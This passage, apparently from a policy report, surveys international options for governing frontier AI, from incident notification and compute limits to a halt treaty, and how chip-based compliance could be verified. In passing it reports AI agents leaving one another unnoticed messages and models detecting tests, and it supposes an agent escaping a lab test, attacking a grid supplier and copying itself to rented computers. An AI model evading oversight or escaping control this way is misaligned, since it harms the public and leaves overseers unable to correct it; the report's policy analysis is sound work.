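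### Shared tests and standards

If countries agree on how to test a model and what result is good enough, a developer can't avoid careful testing by moving abroad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

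Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps that begin with outside testing and go considerably further:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
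2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The first step could have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw agents leaving one another messages in May 2026 but did not understand why it mattered. An embedded evaluator might also have missed the danger, but could at least have told someone outside the company about the messages. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while an evaluator invited by a company may have to leave when the company asks.

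Standards depend on reliable tests, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The leading companies might also favour standards that suit them. All four executives who support the new body run companies that build or sell frontier AI.

### Agreed prohibitions

States can promise never to use AI for certain purposes, however capable their systems become. For example, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

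Such a pledge would be quick to write and would not require either country to open its data centres. But it would be hard to enforce, because a government can deny an attack, as Russia did after NotPetya. A government could now also claim that an AI agent acted without orders, and after the events of 2026 that claim would sometimes be believable.

Countries could also ban systems with particular abilities. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the examples of systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. This kind of ban targets the danger directly, so countries might not need to keep revising it as models become more efficient. But nobody has definitions of these abilities that would hold up against a developer trying to get around them.

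### Verified limits on the scale or pace of training

Countries could limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model, then raise the limit as safety improves. Many people who build frontier AI want governments to have this option. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly worry that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces their successors, and that progress will then be too fast for people to control.

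The letter's signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They are asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and they disagree about what should come next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but it is no evidence that they know how to create it.

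The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a much more detailed plan, "Plan A", a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries continue to build more capable systems, but slowly, under what the group calls a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The US and China could then each take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*.

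The deal would begin with the United States and China and later add countries that have major AI programmes or supply important parts of chips, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). It would not create a single global regulator. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a safeguard called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", meant to keep AI progress reversible. As the name suggests, a country that broke the deal could expect to lose computing power.

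In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that two countries can share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about which of them should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might never accept. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The Baruch Plan ran into a similar problem. A deal is still possible if American leaders fear a disaster more than losing some of their lead.

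A limit on compute also weakens over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for five years, a developer that stayed within the limit could build a model that would take 243 times the limit to build today. To prevent this, countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that makes training more efficient.

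### An international agency or joint laboratory

An international agency could set limits for its members, inspect their data centres and approve large training runs. A joint laboratory would go further and build the most advanced systems itself. Finke discusses a global project of this kind, in which the limits would still apply to everyone else. A single project could decide how much effort to put into safety without pressure from rivals.

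A joint laboratory would need the United States and China as members, since either could build a rival project. Finke thinks such a laboratory might require unprecedented cooperation and that, if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any single member. A country whose membership was essential could demand concessions by threatening to stay out. The laboratory would still have to decide when a more capable system was safe to build, and a mistake could affect every member.

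### A halt to superintelligence development

The most demanding proposal is a treaty to stop superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have published a full draft. It treats training runs differently according to the number of operations they use:

- Up to 10^22 operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
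- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit.

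Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded university laboratories but few households. Because better algorithms would undermine the compute limits, the treaty would restrict research on more efficient training and on more capable general-purpose models. It would exempt narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

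The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that decides unanimously. A technical body would carry out inspections and could pause a monitored training run if the results were alarming. In an emergency, its head could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

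As a last resort, members could use targeted cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that states might do this anyway, and that the treaty would at least require them to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. The proposal's greatest danger is probably that an attack on the wrong data centre could start a war.

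Scher and colleagues accept that there is not yet the political will for a halt, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand, or expected superintelligence only after 2100, could reasonably prefer something milder. MIRI does not expect countries to begin with the full treaty. It suggests that the United States and China first make the pledge on infrastructure and track chips within their borders, then notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. People who oppose a halt could support the early stages for other reasons.

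### Who would act after a blackout in three countries

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during an internal test. The agent breaks into a firm that supplies software to electricity grids, and the power fails in Spain, Portugal and Morocco.

The company knows most about the agent, so it should immediately warn the grid operators and the US government, which should warn the other three governments. Current AI laws require much less, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act would require anyone to tell Morocco. SB 53 would probably require a report to California only if the blackout hurt someone or did more than $1 billion of damage. The AI Act covers "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, so the company could argue that a blackout that ended overnight did not count, or that the Act does not apply to internal tests.

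Gomez and colleagues' criteria would decide whether the countries should respond jointly. Officials would ask these questions first:

1. *Did AI help to cause the incident?* At first the grid operators see only failing equipment. If the company stays silent, officials may discard the case, however bad the blackout is.
2. *Is this kind of incident excluded?* An accident in a company's test is not, but a military operation might be.
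3. *Has one of the three automatic triggers occurred?* It has, because the developer has lost control. The incident escalates.

If the company had noticed the escape in time, the joint response could have begun before the lights went out.

Now suppose that a criminal caused the same blackout with an open-weight model. No developer controlled the model once it was public, so the incident doesn't count as a developer losing control, and officials have to consider the later criteria. They check whether the three power cuts have the same cause and should count as one incident, because three cuts that each rate 3 on a five-level severity scale might rate 4 together. The incident escalates if it reaches level 4 and the countries need one another's help to contain it. A less severe incident that crosses borders leads to an alert. Other criteria cover near misses and permanent damage with effects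 in other countries.

Escalation brings governments together but does not give any of them the power to stop the agent. The company can stop it if it is still running on the company's computers. If the company hesitated, California would have to go to court. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU, but that would not shut down a test in California. If the agent had copied itself to rented computers elsewhere, the authorities there would need their own power to shut it down. Morocco could disconnect its own equipment but would have nothing like the emergency switch Mottley wants for Barbados.

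The draft halt treaty would not solve this problem either. Its technical body can pause a training run, but the agent is already trained, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling trained models would take more invasive measures. The treaty also gives a country five days to answer an inquiry, which is far too slow to help in a blackout.

One workable rule would let the country where the computers are located order the shutdown. That country would have to act within an hour if an affected government showed evidence linking the agent to serious harm, and the two could argue about the evidence later. If a test were shut down by mistake, the company would lose some work, while a delay could leave hospitals without power. Mistakenly shutting down a system that many hospitals relied on could itself be dangerous, so the rule would need a higher standard of evidence for such systems.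 In the criminal's case, ordering a developer to act would not help, and the police would have to find the machines.

### How many countries need to join

| Form of coordination | Harm it mainly addresses | Who needs to join |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Loss of control, and conflict caused by misunderstanding | Two countries are enough to start, but every country with vulnerable networks would benefit |
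| Shared tests and standards | Misuse and loss of control | Countries with frontier developers |
| Agreed prohibitions | Conflict between states | Countries able to do what the agreement forbids |
| Verified limits on training | Loss of control | The US and China first, then the main chip suppliers |
| Agency or joint laboratory | Loss of control, and conflict caused by racing | The US, China and any other country able to compete |
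| Halt to superintelligence | Loss of control | Eventually every country |

A small group of countries could do a good deal to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because so few can train the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, they would probably have a couple of years before another country caught up. That might be long enough for some useful safety research, but a halt lasting decades would need almost every country to join.

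To address misuse of open-weight models, an agreement about what developers release could also start with few members, because few developers can build a leading one today. But it would soon need more. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell as quickly as the compute required, matching a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1.2 million in four years, which companies in dozens of countries could afford.

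Dealing with models already in circulation would require governments everywhere to protect their own networks, investigate attackers on their territory and share what they learned. An undemanding agreement among 150 countries might therefore do more to reduce this risk than a strict one among five.

### How an agreement would end

Countries may be more willing to accept limits on AI if they know when the limits will end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties going back to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered members that wanted to leave early.

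The obvious conditions for relaxing AI limits all have problems. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months before it preparing to race. A long period without AI incidents might be a result of the limits, so it would not prove that countries could safely lift them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not want to let it decide.

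Finke proposes starting with five-year limits. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end. This plan would give members time to learn, but a country that wanted the limits to end could block agreement until they expired.

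The proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give before it leaves. Finke suggests four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the other members could make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

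### Objections to global control

Some critics fear that global control of AI would concentrate too much power. Under the draft halt treaty, two governments, one of them authoritarian, would oversee much of the world's advanced computing and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that it would be worse if between one and ten people at a private company controlled a superintelligence, which might happen without a treaty. They also suggest that narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries would reduce the risk. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring for decades while the danger remained distant. An incident notification agreement raises far less concern because it gives nobody control over chips or research.

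Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would leave people with today's models and still allow narrow tools for medicine and transport. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that under Plan A, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Those figures come from a scenario, so they are weak evidence that a slowdown would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The delay in benefits is a much stronger objection to a halt of several decades.

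Another worry is that countries that comply would fall behind countries that cheat. Supporters of limits reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But a country could also break the rules openly, and Scher and colleagues concede that if it had kept its chips, it might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but at a much greater economic cost. Finke expects that a great power that broke an agreement would suffer mainly in its reputation, unless members could switch off one another's AI infrastructure.

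Poorer countries have reason to object that others would make the rules for them. The council in the draft halt treaty would at first have only two members, so most countries would accept limits on chips and research without having a vote. Those that refused could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the treaty quickly, and that other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits would matter to a country that could never afford its own frontier developer, but they would depend on the goodwill of the United States and China. The treaty would be fairer if it guaranteed access, gave poorer countries a share of the votes and funded incident response teams. It would probably also be more effective against misuse, because an attacker with an open-weight model can work from any country that stays out.

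## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government that restrains its own AI developers will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Most plans for checking this focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Code and electricity are harder to monitor, since a model's code fits on a disk and electricity has many other uses.

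Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give one of the most detailed accounts of how the checks could work, in a RAND working paper that nobody had formally peer-reviewed when it came out. Each country would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. The chips really did the work that the country declared.
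2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The country has no large groups of chips that it didn't declare.

A verification system is only about as effective as its weakest check, because a violator will choose the kind of cheating that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a violator would hide a data centre.

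### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. A secret factory is unlikely for years because it would need ASML's machines. Each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Inspectors could register every new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

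Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though Epoch looked only for large sites.

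Large data centres are easy to spot. One with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. From above, a centre with 1,000 chips looks much like any other building with commercial air conditioning.

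Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using this method to enforce American export controls, along with audits of how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer. Negotiators could later include the methods that work in a treaty.

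### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | How it works | What it adds when other layers fail | Main weakness |
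|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of the programs and data they run | Shows exactly what a chip did, which outside measurements can only estimate | Current features are probably hackable, and some flaws are impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Doesn't depend on trusting the chip or its maker | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
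| Sensors and repeated work | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat random parts of the declared work | Can reveal unexplained work even if the digital records are false | Too imprecise to catch small jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Needs no new technology, and can expose tampering with the devices | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
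| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Can expose a violation that nobody volunteers to report | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Works without the other country's cooperation | Third countries can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors could use the sensors to audit the work a data centre declares. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it declares work that needs 50 million, but its power meters show that the chips were busy all month, inspectors would ask what used the other 22 million.

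Repeating part of the declared work requires handling a developer's most valuable secrets, so this kind of inspection can also reveal too much. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work in a computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers, and the country under inspection would control what left the building. Little more than a verdict would come out, although a great deal of data could go in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses an earlier step, which is recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence about declared chips but would not help them find undeclared ones.

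Insiders who report violations can strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with chips or sensors usually takes several people. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. This safeguard will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, since fewer people will know what a developer is doing.

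The evidence will sometimes be ambiguous, since a broken meter and a secret training run could produce the same odd reading. Baker and colleagues list responses that a country could try in turn, from asking for an explanation to inspecting the site more closely or demanding that work there pause. They also discuss chips that would enforce the rules automatically by blocking prohibited work. Whoever controlled these chips could shut down another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

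### What is ready and what would take years

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long some of the main tools would take:

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, with access to the sites |
| A register of chips, their owners and locations | Less than a year |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
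| New chips that can securely prove their location | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most older chips |

Two years later the technical tools are still not ready to deploy, partly because few people have worked on them. Baker and colleagues report that one of the main kinds of add-on device received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers now building verification technology.

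Some parts of a system for checking compliance exist as prototypes. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic using confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. But Anthropic was cooperating, and inspectors would need much stronger protection against a government that owned the chips and wanted to deceive them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips offer that protection, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

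An agreement could start without these tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can tell one computation from another. Better tools would let the centres reopen for permitted work, so the tools' main benefit may be to make an agreement cheaper.

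Scher and Thiergart similarly think countries could probably verify many AI agreements, even at short notice, if they had the political will to let inspectors in. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers see verification as a way for the two countries to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

### How many chips a violator would have to hide

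Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, would need this long to complete one:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours

A violator could use many chips for a short time or a few chips for a long time. The last column of the table assumes that training methods become three times more efficient each year, so after two years, training an equally capable model takes a ninth of the compute.

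| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Time needed today | Time needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 7.9 years | About 320 days |

Today, a country that hid only 10,000 chips would need most of a year to finish the training run. During that time, an employee might talk or an inspector might notice the power use. With 1,000 chips, the model would probably be out of date before the run finished. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss small sites, as long as they can find the large ones.

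A stricter limit makes the inspectors' job harder. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in this example, so 1,000 hidden chips could reach its limit in 29 days. Such a limit would prevent a larger number of dangerous models, but only if inspectors could find sites that satellites tend to miss.

### Why a fixed limit stops working

After two years of such progress, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the limit. If members lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to notice much smaller discrepancies. At the data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error in one month's accounts is 7.2 million chip-hours. That is about a tenth of the chip-hours a forbidden run takes today, but nearly all of the 7.7 million that an equivalent run would take two years later.

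Restrictions on research into better training methods would need checking too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might do it. Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, but inspectors could monitor the compute researchers need to test them and the few people with the skill to advance the frontier. If AI systems could replace those experts, the research would be harder to detect.

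Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification more as a way to give governments time to learn what the newest systems can do and prepare defences before those abilities spread to everyone.

In Gan's model, cooperation on a pause lasts only about 19 months even if AI methods don't improve, because both countries keep installing chips. By then a secret project in the weaker country could catch up in 6.9 months, which is too fast for affordable monitoring to deter. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 11 months. Taking two months to respond to a violation after discovering it would shorten the agreement by the same amount. More efficient methods would presumably shorten it further.

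If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last more than 25 months. Limiting new chips would address the cause directly. But close rivals may need cheaper monitoring before an agreement can begin. A weaker country that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in only 4.4 months.

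Gan also finds that deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection. With the model's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably want better odds, and would have to pay for closer monitoring.

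### Cases that are hard to verify

Running a model is harder to monitor than training one. A small group of chips can run a dangerous model, and power meters may be too imprecise to reveal it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's parameters inside closely monitored data centres. They also favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could still answer users' questions, because text is little data to send, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

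In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers made a more drastic proposal, a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed to run existing ones. Two of the researchers say in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last about ten years, though members of the group acknowledge in Mint that its length would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what every new chip was computing. But older chips could still train models until countries retired them, and the new ones would not stop people from misusing an approved model.

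Distributed computing lets developers combine chips at several sites in one training run, so a building's size becomes a poorer guide to what it can do. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only about 5,000 chips. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Whistleblower programmes could remain useful, because a project spread over many sites may need more staff.

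*Existing chips* could undermine an agreement from the start. About a million might remain unaccounted for, ten times the 100,000 that could finish the example run in 29 days. They probably belong to many different owners, so a million is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster rather than a likely size. Tracking production would stop the hidden stock from growing, but methods are improving threefold each year, so the same chips could do the equivalent of nine times as much after two years.

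Stolen parameters let a thief skip training, so counting chip-hours would not reveal the theft. Encrypting a model so that only approved chips can read it might help, but this depends on the hardware security that Baker and colleagues consider weak. Members of an agreement would also want to know that the others were protecting their models, which would be hard to check without revealing how to steal the models.
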